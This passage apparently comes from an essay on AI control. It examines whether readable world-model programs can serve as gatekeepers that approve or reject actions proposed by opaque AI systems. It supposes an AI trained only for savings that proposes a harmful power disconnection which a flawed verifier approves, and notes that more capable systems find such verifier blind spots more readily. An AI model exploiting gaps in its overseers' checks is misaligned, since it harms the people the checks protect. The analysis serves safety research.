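- every score or shortcut the planner uses is also readable, with no neural network judging which positions look promising;
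- the perception front-end gives the variables the meanings that their names suggest;
- people can follow the parts of the program that the plan depends on;
- the language model doesn't change the program after people have read it.

Even then, a reader learns only what the planner predicts, which may be wrong. The hospital's planner could have met all four conditions and still cut off the power, because neither the planner nor its readers had information about the fuel.

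A gatekeeper needs a better program than this, because an opaque AI proposes the actions and the program only judges them. The program can leave out some of what the AI knows and reject some safe actions, but it must not treat any unsafe action the AI might propose as safe. An AI that knew about the shared tank but had been rewarded in training only for savings could still propose the disconnection, and the verifier would approve it. A more capable AI searches more widely, so it is more likely to find actions that the program wrongly treats as safe.

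Letting a planner use only the program does not reduce performance in some settings, such as the new board games, where it worked better than letting a language model choose the moves. In other settings, such as Pong, it can reduce performance a lot.

GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 with only its written notes than when it also kept its hidden reasoning. In both cases, the model still used its weights to choose every action, so the scores don't measure how much worse a frontier model would do if it couldn't choose the actions itself.

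A planner restricted to a fixed program also stops learning. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* acknowledges that a world model separated from its AI stops improving unless people find another way to improve it. If they ask a language model to update the program, they have to read the changes and consider again what the program leaves out.
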